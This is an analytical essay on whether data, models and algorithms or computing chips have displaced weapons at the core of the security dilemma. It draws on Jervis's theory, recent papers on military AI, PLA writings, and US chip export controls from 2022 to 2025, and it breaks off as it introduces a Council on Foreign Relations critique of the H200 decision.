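# Have data, models and algorithms replaced hardware at the core of the security dilemma?

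## The security dilemma and what states compete over

The security dilemma, a concept from the study of international politics, is a situation in which steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so that they respond in kind. Building weapons is the usual example; the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) adds military alerts and new alliances.

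For most of the concept's history, scholars had physical arms in mind, such as battleships, tanks and missiles. Artificial intelligence has started a debate about whether the security dilemma still centers on such weapons. States now also compete over AI, and *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reduces that competition to data, algorithms and computing power. If these ingredients, or the AI systems built from them, now worry rivals more than fleets and missiles do, the center of the dilemma has moved, and arms control aimed at fleets and missiles would not address it.

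### How states that want peace end up arming

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma." In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950), he traced the problem to groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group worries about attack or domination, so it gathers power. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and because nobody ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues. Herz had the atomic standoff of his own day in mind, but the pattern he described does not depend on a particular weapon, and he thought it was as old as human society.

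*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) remarks that Herz identified the idea without taking it very far. Most later work builds on Robert Jervis's version. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins by contrasting states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a safer neighborhood without alarming their neighbors. States can seldom protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid another country's coast, cut its trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would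 bring British forces any closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but Britain could hold German colonies and trade hostage in any quarrel, which the Germans knew even if the British tended to forget it.

Fear alone can produce an arms competition, even among states that all want the same thing. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag and all eat well if every man holds his post. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay has a reason to chase the rabbit himself. Voicing that doubt makes matters worse, because the others then doubt him. Trapping the stag corresponds to disarmament, and everyone chasing rabbits corresponds to an arms competition.

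Cooperation is harder in the prisoner's dilemma, named for two suspects who each gain by informing on the other. Each state would most like to arm while the other stays disarmed, so it may arm out of greed as well as fear. Arming is the only rational move if the states play once, but cooperation becomes possible again if they expect to keep playing indefinitely. The table ranks the outcomes for one state, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

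| Outcome | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states disarm | 1 | 2 |
| This state arms, its rival does not | 2 | 1 |
| Both states arm | 3 | 3 |
| The rival arms, this state does not | 4 | 4 |

The bottom row is the same in both games. Jervis calls this outcome "being exploited" and argues that fear of it drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else.

He works only with rankings, but putting numbers on the stag hunt makes the reason visible. Let the four outcomes be worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a state, from best to worst, and let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival will disarm. Disarming is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Disarming wins whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose that standing disarmed before an armed rival means conquest, and give it a value of −7 in place of 1. The same comparison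 requires *p* to exceed 0.9. The state still likes mutual disarmament best, and its opinion of the rival may not have changed at all, but it now needs near-certainty before it will take the risk. (In the prisoner's dilemma, played once, no value of *p* is high enough.)

This is why vulnerable states behave worse than safe ones with similar aims. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and could not wait that long, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to interfere in his neighbors' internal affairs. A state can let others act first only if it can survive misjudging them. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether the country could safely let a rival go first. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States was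 secure enough to live with a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first.

### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis then asks when one state's gain in safety really does come at another's expense. His answer depends on two variables.

One factor is the offense-defense balance, or how easy attacking is compared with defending. Jervis splits it into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces it already has, it is better for the state to strike or to wait.

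The spending question determines how arms races develop. Suppose one state adds $100 million of arms, and either side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. The rival restores its safety for $50 million, the first state replies with $25 million, and the exchange dies out after a total of about $200 million. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50, the replies grow to $150 million, then $225 million, then almost $340 million, and only exhaustion or an agreement stops them. The striking question determines how crises develop. If the side that strikes first wins, a state that expects war has a reason to start it, and it knows that its opponent is thinking the same.

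Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can matter more than the actual balance. Before 1914, most European decision makers thought the offense had a big advantage, because Bismarck's wars had been quick, with limited losses. They therefore armed fast, sought allies in advance and rushed to mobilize. In fact, trenches and machine guns favored the defense, and the war was long and deadly.

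The other variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell offensive from defensive capabilities, or military from civilian ones. Jervis's clearest case of a defensive asset is a line of forts and fixed guns, which can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy territory. Other weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, since they have to wait for the other side's planes, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Jervis concedes that no clean definition exists, but holds that it is often enough to ask whether a weapon helps an attacker more than it helps a defender. He says little about telling military from civilian capabilities, but remarks that new transport links alarm neighbors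 more when they have no commercial value, because then the only reason to build them is military. Conversely, when businesses badly want a technology, its commercial value hides whatever military purpose it has.

Putting the two variables together gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may still find compatible ways to be safe |
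| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; attackers give warning | Doubly stable |

The top-left position is the worst. A peaceful state there buys the same weapons as an aggressor, so its purchases don't reassure other states. Because defending is expensive, the best way to protect what it has is to attack, so it also acts like an aggressor. Arms races are likely, and crises tend to turn into war. Jervis knows of no perfect example, but Europe before 1914 comes close.

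Most of history, in his view, belongs in the top right. Military postures are ambiguous there because armies and mobile guns can support both attack and defense, but defending is usually easier than attacking. States can therefore react slowly, and a neighbor's military spending gives some evidence of its intentions. In the bottom left, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive arms, but it still has to watch its neighbors because an attack might succeed. In the bottom right, states can show peaceful intent and defense is easier than attack. Jervis thinks the superpowers of his day could have approached this situation by relying on missile submarines, which could retaliate against cities but were poor weapons for destroying each other.

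He also claims that Europe would have been in that safest world in the first decade of the twentieth century if its leaders had understood their own technology. This is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere in the article that nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive arms in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. His claim that the defense had the advantage is better supported, because the First World War tested it.

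Glaser credits Jervis with explaining why rivalry varies so much even though the lack of a world government is constant, but faults him for not showing how rational states spiral into hostility. Glaser argues that if a neighbor's arms reveal nothing about its motives, they should not change anyone's opinion of it. Randall Schweller, whom Glaser cites as dissenting, argues that once a truly greedy state is present, other states face a threat rather than a security dilemma. Jervis himself later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recounts in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. There are similar doubts about whether it drives the rivalry between the United States and China.

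### Data, algorithms, compute and what they produce

Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, also from Georgetown's CSET, summarizes modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

Data are recorded examples, such as photographs, text or sensor readings. For many tasks, people first have to label them, for instance by noting what each photograph shows. An algorithm is a sequence of instructions precise enough for a computer to carry out. The idea is much older than AI, and one military example is the calculation of firing tables (NDU Press, 2026). Compute can mean either the chips and data centers that do the calculating or the amount of calculation they supply (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

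A small example shows how these fit together. Suppose an army wants software that tells tanks from trucks in aerial photographs. Analysts collect several thousand photographs and label each "tank" or "truck". For simplicity, the software checks for only two features, a gun barrel and an open cargo bed, and scores each as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It multiplies each score by a number and adds up the results. A total near 1 means tank, and a total near 0 means truck.

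The two numbers start at arbitrary values, say 0.2 for the barrel and 0.5 for the cargo bed. The first photograph shows a tank, with a barrel and no cargo bed, so the total is 0.2. It should have been 1, which leaves an error of 0.8. The training algorithm is the rule for correcting errors, and in this case it adjusts the number that produced the error by half the error. The barrel's number rises to 0.6. The next photograph shows a truck. The total is 0.5 when it should have been 0, so the cargo bed's number drops to 0.25. After enough photographs, the barrel's number settles close to 1 and the cargo bed's close to 0, and the software sorts tanks from trucks.

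Those two numbers are weights. The trained system is called the model, and for practical purposes it is a file of weights. The photographs and their labels were the data, the correction rule was the algorithm, and the hardware that did the multiplying was the compute.

Real image models differ mainly in that they are much larger and nobody gives them a list of features. They take in raw images and pass them through many layers of weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that, during training, the early layers come to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into whole objects. That takes far more weights and arithmetic. GPT-3, the text generator that the CSET paper uses as its example, had around 175 billion learned numbers, which OpenAI set by training it on about 540 gigabytes of human writing. (The paper calls GPT-3 itself an algorithm. Usage is loose, but the learned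 numbers belong to the model.) According to Bengio and colleagues, developers now use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months for the initial stage of training alone, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Each use of the finished model also takes compute.

A model's weights are expensive to make but cheap to copy, whereas copying a battleship means building another one. Anyone who obtains the tank-spotting file and has chips to run it on can use it without collecting or labeling any photographs. Developers of open-weight models put their weights online for anyone to download.

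### Two kinds of hardware

In this debate, "hardware" can mean either weapons, such as missiles, ships, aircraft, drones and munitions, as students of military affairs use the word, or computing hardware, as AI researchers use it. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which a US congressional commission on China wrote for lawmakers, uses the second sense. Its "Hardware" section covers graphics processors, memory, chip factories and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, but no weapons.

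The claim that data, models and algorithms have replaced hardware can mean that a rival's AI now alarms states more than its missiles and ships do, or that clever software and good data now matter more than the chips they depend on. An analyst who thinks AI will dominate future wars, and that whoever has the most chips will dominate AI, accepts the first claim and rejects the second. Evidence about weapons is also of little use in judging the importance of chips, and vice versa. For example, a cheap drone sinking an expensive ship is relevant to which weapons a country should buy, but has little bearing on whether it can do without advanced chips.

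### What would count as replacement

In the reading that fits Jervis's theory, the core of the security dilemma is the asset whose build-up by one state most alarms others and leads them to respond, rather than the one that costs the most, wins the most battles or features in the most speeches. For Britain before the First World War, that asset was the German fleet.

States can also compete over things other than weapons. Jervis notes that in the late nineteenth century a good deal of diplomatic correspondence and intelligence work concerned railways, because they changed where an army could reach. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered a line to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money. The memorandum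 concluded that Britain should build, without considering the possibility that neither country would.

The railway case resembles the argument people now make about AI, and shows where that argument can go wrong. The British feared railways because they would carry Russian troops. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, reasoned that Russia could not bring its superior numbers to bear as long as Afghanistan had few roads and no railways. The railways became an object of rivalry in their own right, but the British still feared the army, which shows that an asset can join hardware at the core of the security dilemma without replacing it.

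Jervis's theory suggests five tests for telling the two apart.

- Can the new assets substitute for hardware? If a state can get the same military result from better data, models or algorithms with fewer weapons or fewer chips, a rival has reason to shift its attention. If the software is useless without the hardware, counting hardware still makes sense. The answer may differ between weapons and chips.
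- Does a lead in them last? The fear of being exploited is a fear of falling behind and paying for it. When a state can copy or match a rival's advance within months, it can usually afford to wait and see.
- Do they decide fighting? A state that loses nothing on the battlefield by lagging in some technology has little cause to panic about it, however impressive the technology is.
- Do they worsen Jervis's two conditions, by favoring the attacker or by making it harder to tell what a capability is for? Assets that do both push states toward the doubly dangerous world.
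- Do rivals react to them as they do to arms? An asset at the core of the dilemma should produce the pattern Herz described, with one side's build-up followed by the other's.

The tests interact. A six-month lead matters little if wars are long and defenders have the edge, but it could matter a great deal if an attacker can win in a week. Jervis makes the same point about industrial strength, which does not help a state if the war ends before its factories can supply the army. Reactions are the most direct evidence but also the easiest to misread, because governments also spend heavily on technology for growth or prestige, or because they want to expand. A strong reaction also does not show that the asset deserves it. The powers of 1914 raced to acquire the means for a quick offensive victory, which none of them could achieve.

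## The case that data and models now matter most

Someone who thinks data and models have overtaken hardware would argue that weapons are only as useful as the information that directs them. On this view, armed forces now collect far more data than people can read, so the side with better models understands the battle sooner and acts first. Those models need not be the largest or the newest, so a state can build them without having the most chips. A rival with better models could then beat a better-armed opponent, and this should now worry governments more than how many ships or missiles the rival has.

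Few authors make the whole argument. American writers have argued carefully for parts of it, and the boldest statements of its conclusion come from Chinese military newspapers.

### Analytic superiority

In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that "analytic superiority" has become the critical element of military advantage. A force has analytic superiority when it can collect and process data, build models from it and put those models into military systems, while keeping the enemy from doing the same. Robert Grossman directs a data science center at the University of Chicago, and Emily Goldman is a cyber strategist at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

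They do not think the underlying idea is new, and one of their examples is British air defense in the Second World War. Radar showed controllers where German bombers were, but a fighter had to fly to where the bombers were going to be. Controllers found that point with a rule called the Tizzy angle, named after the scientist Henry Tizard. They drew a line from the fighter to the bomber, measured the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sent the fighter off at the same angle from its own end of the line. The two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the tip together. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 30 degrees, each flies about 23 miles, which takes just under six minutes at 240 miles an hour.

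According to Grossman and Goldman, the rule raised the interception rate to about 90 percent when controllers knew the bomber's altitude, and it cut several minutes from the time needed to set a course. It made every fighter more valuable at almost no cost, but it was useful only to an air force that had fighters to send.

In their Iraq example, the gain came from data. In 2007 the NSA deployed a system there called the Real Time Regional Gateway in response to the growing threat of roadside bombs. It combined intercepted signals with information from raids, satellite images and reports of enemy movements, and processed everything inside the war zone. Information that used to take days or weeks to reach troops now took hours or even minutes. American forces in Iraq already had far better weapons than the people planting the bombs, so here information supplied something that more weapons could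 not. Grossman and Goldman measure the gain in speed, though, not in attacks prevented.

### The wrong race

Grossman and Goldman argue that militaries racing to deploy AI are in the wrong race. Deploying a lot of AI, or the most powerful AI, does not by itself give a military an advantage over a particular enemy. A model usually produces only a score. For example, a model that monitors a computer network might rate how likely each user is to be an insider threat. Some system then has to act on that rating, and someone has to measure the result to know whether the action worked. Grossman and Goldman compare the process to climbing a ladder. A force has to complete a software project, then a data management project, then a machine learning project, and it can fail at any stage.

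Their framework for managing this, the "analytic diamond," has four parts: data, models, computing infrastructure and operations, which means putting models into use. An overarching strategy guides which opportunities to fund. (Near the end of the article, they instead list the parts as modeling, operations, infrastructure and strategy, with no separate entry for data.) In each part, a force can try to do something new, or to work better or faster. It can also attack the enemy's version, for instance by poisoning the data that an opposing intelligence service feeds to its models.

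Google is their commercial example. In 2003 it unveiled a file system that let it analyze data on a scale nobody had managed before, and it later added an algorithm that exploited the system. Competitors got comparable tools only when an open-source version appeared, and by then Google was using the next generation. The example shows how an advantage can build up across several parts of the diamond, but much of Google's advantage was infrastructure. Analytic superiority includes computing hardware, so it can hardly replace hardware.

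Grossman and Goldman's claim that bears on chips is that a force does not need the latest or most advanced model, only enough understanding of its data to build a "good enough" one and put it to use. They give two main reasons. First, better data can make up for less data, so a small model built for one job often does that job as well as a giant general one. Second, a model that soldiers are using is worth more than a superior model still in the laboratory. They add that smaller specialized models found some of the same serious software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model found in the spring of 2026.

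The smaller models found some of the flaws, but an attacker may need one they missed. The claim that a weaker model can be good enough is most convincing for narrow, repetitive jobs, such as recognizing vehicles in photographs, and least convincing for jobs that only the strongest models can do.

Grossman and Goldman criticize the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy for chasing the most powerful models, and they close with a thought experiment. Blue uses the newest models to support its commanders and supply a distant war. Red puts small models on mobile phones, links nearby phones into networks and gains an overwhelming analytic advantage in the first 24 hours. They ask which side would have the advantage but don't answer. Red's plan looks good if a day is long enough to settle the war, but Blue's logistics would start to matter if its forces survived the day.

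### The LLM Mirage

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) disputes the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute, the processing power supplied by hardware, went into building it, and that restricting compute is therefore enough to prevent misuse. LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, trace this belief to research showing that language models improved predictably as developers increased their size, data and compute. Regulators wanted something they could measure, and compute is much easier to measure than intentions. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the dangers, but its rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

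A threshold like this can catch an enormous model that has no military use and miss a small one that guides munitions. Gupta and Reddie point to capable Chinese models trained on chips that export rules allowed, small models on Ukrainian drones, and Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for identifying radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

Their deeper argument is that advantage increasingly goes to whoever can destroy expensive things with cheap ones, and that a small model can shift that ratio more than a large one. If a hypothetical drone costs $5,000 and one in ten destroys its target, a $1 million vehicle, each kill costs $50,000. If a better targeting model, which need not be large, raises the success rate to one in two, each kill costs $10,000. In Jervis's terms, the price of offsetting a dollar of the enemy's armor falls from five cents to one. Destroying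 100 vehicles would then take about 200 drones instead of 1,000.

Gupta and Reddie therefore want to define weaponization by intent and capability, without reference to compute. They count an AI system as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to make either materially easier. A system also counts if it could do these things immediately, whatever its developer intended. A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not count. They draw on the laws of war, which regulate weapons by their effects and how armies use them, as well as by what they are made of.

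This standard identifies what people fear better than a count of calculations does, but the phrase "asymmetric advantage" is broad. Gupta and Reddie apply it to intelligence analysis and logistics, and say it is meant to single out capabilities that could plausibly change the outcome of a war. Regulators would still have to decide which logistics software meets that description. Gupta and Reddie propose continual testing to address this. Each test would specify the data, the measure of success, the operating conditions and the hardware, and the results would be used to revise export rules. If a test showed that a dangerous job could run on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds, so the proposal could restrict more computing hardware than the current approach does. They also say explicitly that they do not consider compute irrelevant.

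### What the conclusion still needs

Both papers reject the idea that the biggest model is the one that matters, but they disagree about whether an unused model matters. Grossman and Goldman want the United States to win battles, so for them a model that stays in the laboratory doesn't count. Gupta and Reddie want controls to cover dangerous systems, so for them a laboratory model counts as soon as it is capable of serious harm. Gupta and Reddie's approach fits the security dilemma better, because states react to what a rival could do as well as to what it is doing.

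Neither paper claims that data and models have displaced hardware, and their arguments support that conclusion only with several more premises. For weapons, the most obvious premise is that data and models can replace arms rather than just make them more effective. In the drone example, software did the work of 800 drones, but the army still needed the other 200. The two sides' weapons would also have to be similar enough, or cheap enough, for software to determine which side has the advantage.

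The advantage would also have to be hard to copy, and on this point the "good enough" argument weakens the position it is meant to support. If a force needs only a good enough model, and such models are easy to get, then models can't give one force an advantage over another. The scarce things would be data about a particular enemy and the skill to use it. The argument therefore supports the case for data, and perhaps for organization, more than the case for models.

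Finally, rivals would have to fear the software more than the weapons it directs. But a targeting model might worry them because of the forces behind it, as Russia's railways worried the British.

Data and models would displace chips only if states could both train and run all the models they need on modest computing hardware. A model small enough for a drone makes this plausible for drones, but it is much weaker evidence about the needs of an intelligence service that wants to run thousands of copies of a large model around the clock.

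### Writers who go further

Some Americans have come close to claiming that data, models and algorithms have replaced hardware at the core of the security dilemma. Weinbaum and Shanahan report that in January 2017 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, asserted that whoever collects and organizes the most data will keep technological superiority. Grossman and Goldman disagree, saying that larger is not necessarily better. Ylli Bajraktari, who ran a US government commission on AI, uses the strongest language. In *How AI is Reshaping the Battlefield*, he calls data, advanced algorithms and computing power "the weapons that will determine the fight for information." But computing power depends on hardware, and the fight for information is only part of a war.

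Chinese military writers describe modern warfare as passing through three stages. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) explains these stages in a review of more than 100 articles connected to the Chinese military (the PLA). Mechanization means acquiring modern weapons in quantity. Informatization means collecting data from those weapons and connecting them. "Intelligentization" means using AI to manage the resulting flood of information, automate weapons and speed up decisions.

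Speed is the reason these writers stress most. According to a contributor to PLA Daily (2021), the Chinese military's official newspaper, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001, 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003 and almost no time in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. The writer concluded that commanders who rely on experience alone are now too slow, and that abilities derived from data, models and algorithms will be the ultimate contest of human intelligence. The Nagorno-Karabakh example fits this conclusion poorly, because the delay there was cut by an improvement in weapons hardware: the same drone could find a target and strike it.

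According to The Washington Times (2019), Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University argued that the side with better algorithms will foresee how a battle will develop, choose the best way to fight it and in effect win before it starts. He called this contest the "algorithm game." Jamestown Foundation's *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* traces the phrase to the Chinese name for algorithmic game theory, a branch of computer science. Another writer, in PLA Daily (2020), argued that informatized war has people in the loop whereas intelligentized war has data in the loop, so the two sides will fight first over control of data.

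In a 2025 article that Wang and colleagues quote, two officers in an air defense brigade propose assigning weapons to targets the way a taxi dispatcher assigns cars to passengers. Traditionally, planners decide in advance which aircraft or missile battery will strike a target. The officers' system would publish a list of targets as they appear, compare what every available weapon could do to each one, and assign the strike automatically. If this worked, individual weapons would become interchangeable, and the dispatching software would be what a military most needed to protect and its rivals most feared. This is probably the best reason anyone has given to expect software to replace weapons at the center of the security dilemma, though the software would still need weapons to assign.

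Writing in a Taiwanese navy journal, Zhang warns in *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming* that AI systems the PLA uses for war games can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture. Taiwan's navy plans to preserve its ships by hiding them, and a model that can infer where they are would undermine that plan even if the PLA added no missiles. Zhang recommends feeding the models corrupted data and decoys.

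These ideas are not settled doctrine. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, surveyed 52 Chinese articles from October 2017 to December 2020 and found no official consensus on what intelligent warfare is. Some writers called data the "new oil" or expected war to become a contest between algorithms. But one of them insisted that complete data and advanced algorithms are useless without strong computing power, and most thought people would remain decisive, several of them on Marxist and Maoist grounds. Pollpeter and Kerrigan also caution that these were media articles and may not match what the technology can do.

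There is disagreement about hardware too. A contributor to PLA Daily (2019) wrote that the technology of the main weapons defines a form of warfare, and that changes in organization and methods follow from it. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, a Chinese academic article on AI and the forms of war, expect AI to make existing forces more effective without affecting the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a rival's models could not displace nuclear weapons in importance unless they threatened its opponent's nuclear forces. Huang (2020), in *智能武器*, predicts that AI will sharpen the security dilemma and make a new arms race unavoidable, but the prediction is about intelligent weapons, which are hardware with AI inside.

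The PLA's own researchers complain that they lack the data all this requires. In the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they report too few underwater datasets and too little real-world data on complex air combat, and propose using artificial data and algorithms that can learn from small samples. Wang and colleagues think the best remedy is to use AI systems in exercises or in combat. That makes data valuable but also ties it to weapons hardware, since a force needs ships, aircraft and drones in the field to collect it. Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of faster decision cycles and cooperation among AI systems in PLA publications. But Chinese state television reported in January 2026 that researchers were testing software with which one operator can control more than 200 drones.

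China's spending plans likewise put AI alongside weapons. In March 2026, a military spokesman presenting the defense budget listed intelligentization as a priority together with mechanization and informatization. According to Guo (2026), this was the first time that had happened. The budget was also to pay for advanced weapons and upgrades to traditional forces.

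## The case that computing chips matter most

The contest may also have moved from one kind of hardware to another, with the chips and data centers that train and run AI replacing ships and missiles at its center. Published data and algorithms spread quickly, and anyone who obtains a model can copy it, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. A state that wants the best AI therefore has to secure chips, and it can hold a rival back by keeping chips away from it. The United States has tried to do this to China since 2022.

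### Buchanan's argument for compute

Ben Buchanan made the argument in 2020, before he joined the White House and helped write the policy. According to Gupta and Reddie, *The AI Triad* calls data "overvalued and overhyped" as a strategic choke point. Buchanan's *Foreign Affairs* article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, explains why compute is a better choke point.

The computing power used by top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Training GPT-3 took the equivalent of 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day, and without that computing power its data and algorithm would have been useless. The supply of chips was concentrated. A new chip factory cost upward of $20 billion, and that cost doubled about every four years. American companies dominated the software for designing chips, and the leading factories were in the United States, South Korea and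 Taiwan. Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China had plenty of data and good algorithms but imported 84 percent of its chips, although it had first set out to build its own chip industry in 1977.

Data give a country no comparable leverage over a rival. The think tank IFP points out that Chinese companies have the same access as American ones to the public internet data that developers use. This argument applies well to chatbots but is weaker for military uses, because recordings of a particular navy's submarines are not on the public internet and that navy can keep them secret.

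Buchanan had doubts about banning chip sales, too, because Chinese chipmakers might grow faster without Western competition. He thought restricting the machines that make chips was more promising, because China was less likely to develop those on its own.

### Why chips are easier to control than data or models

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because outsiders can detect it, its owner can withhold it, regulators can count it, and few companies make the chips.

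Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. Data centers can cover several football fields, and they need permits and a large power supply. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. By contrast, the 540 gigabytes of text used to train GPT-3 would fit on a laptop. However, some data centers may be underground or inside other industrial sites, and a satellite photograph of a data center does not show what its chips are calculating.

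Withholding chips works because whoever has a chip can cut off everyone else's access to it, and because two users cannot use the same computing time. Sellers feel this acutely in a shortage, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that American AI companies "can't get enough" chips. Published data and algorithms are different because one user's copy takes nothing from another's. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A company can keep a model's weights secret, but a single theft is enough to give someone else a copy.

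Chips are harder to control than missiles in one respect. Lennart Heim, one of Sastry's co-authors, notes in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a user can access AI chips from anywhere. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one in Malaysia, so a government that wants to withhold computing power has to control who logs in as well as who buys.

Counting chips gives an outsider a rough idea of what their owner can do, and nobody can make a similar calculation for a team of engineers. Sastry and colleagues put the H100's peak speed at 990 trillion calculations per second and assume that training achieves 30 percent of it, or about 300 trillion. At that rate, Amazon's 20,000 chips could do about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, so the cluster could have trained it in about 39 days. A model at the 10²⁶ threshold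 in President Biden's executive order would have taken more than six months. The number of chips limits the size of the training run but not how good the model is, because a better algorithm gets more out of each calculation.

A few companies also dominate the supply chain. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has 88 percent of the world market for graphics processors used in AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has an effective monopoly on the lithography machines that leading factories need. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a state that loses access to them can't quickly find another supplier.

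Sastry and colleagues rate each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties.

| | Can outsiders detect it? | Can its owner withhold it? | Can regulators count it? | Do few suppliers make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | High | High | High | High |
| **Data** | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Algorithms** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Talent** | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
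| **Trained model** | Low | Medium | Low | High |

The ratings explain why a government would try to control chips first, but chips could be easy to control without being important. To show that they are important, Sastry and colleagues rely mainly on what developers buy. The compute used to train notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Over that time, the calculation a dollar could buy doubled every two to two and a half years, which would account for only about a 40- to 90-fold increase. Most of the rest came from spending much more money on many more chips, and companies would be unlikely to have kept doing this unless it produced better models. Developers also need chips to run models after training. In 2019, 2020 and 2021, running finished models took 60 percent of the energy that Google used for machine learning.

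### American chip controls from 2022 to 2025

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced license requirements for advanced chips, items going to Chinese supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Licenses to supply Chinese-owned factories that made sufficiently advanced chips faced a "presumption of denial." Americans also needed a license to help such factories.

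The stated reasons were largely military. BIS said China used these items to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalls that officials also cited codebreaking, and says the policy made sense even without assuming AI would become extremely powerful.

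The first version of the controls let Nvidia go on selling China slightly weaker chips, which BIS judged to offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability," according to a policy paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025). In October 2023 the government extended the controls to many more chips and machines, using a measure related to a chip's performance relative to its area. Buchanan now says he would have used that measure from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, earlier.

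In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration introduced a "diffusion framework" to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide. Close allies would get easy access, adversaries would be denied access, and most other countries would get quotas. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shows that officials planned to set those quotas in total processing performance, a measure of calculating capacity, rather than in numbers of chips. The framework also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models, but it could do little about published weights.

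The Trump administration abandoned the framework before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the requirements due to take effect on May 15 and promised a replacement. On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking a share of the revenue. The H200 had nine times the processing power that the existing limits allowed.

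### The case for keeping the controls

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Chris McGuire argues that the H200 decision was a mistake. He worked on the 2022 controls with Buchanan, so he is defending his own policy.

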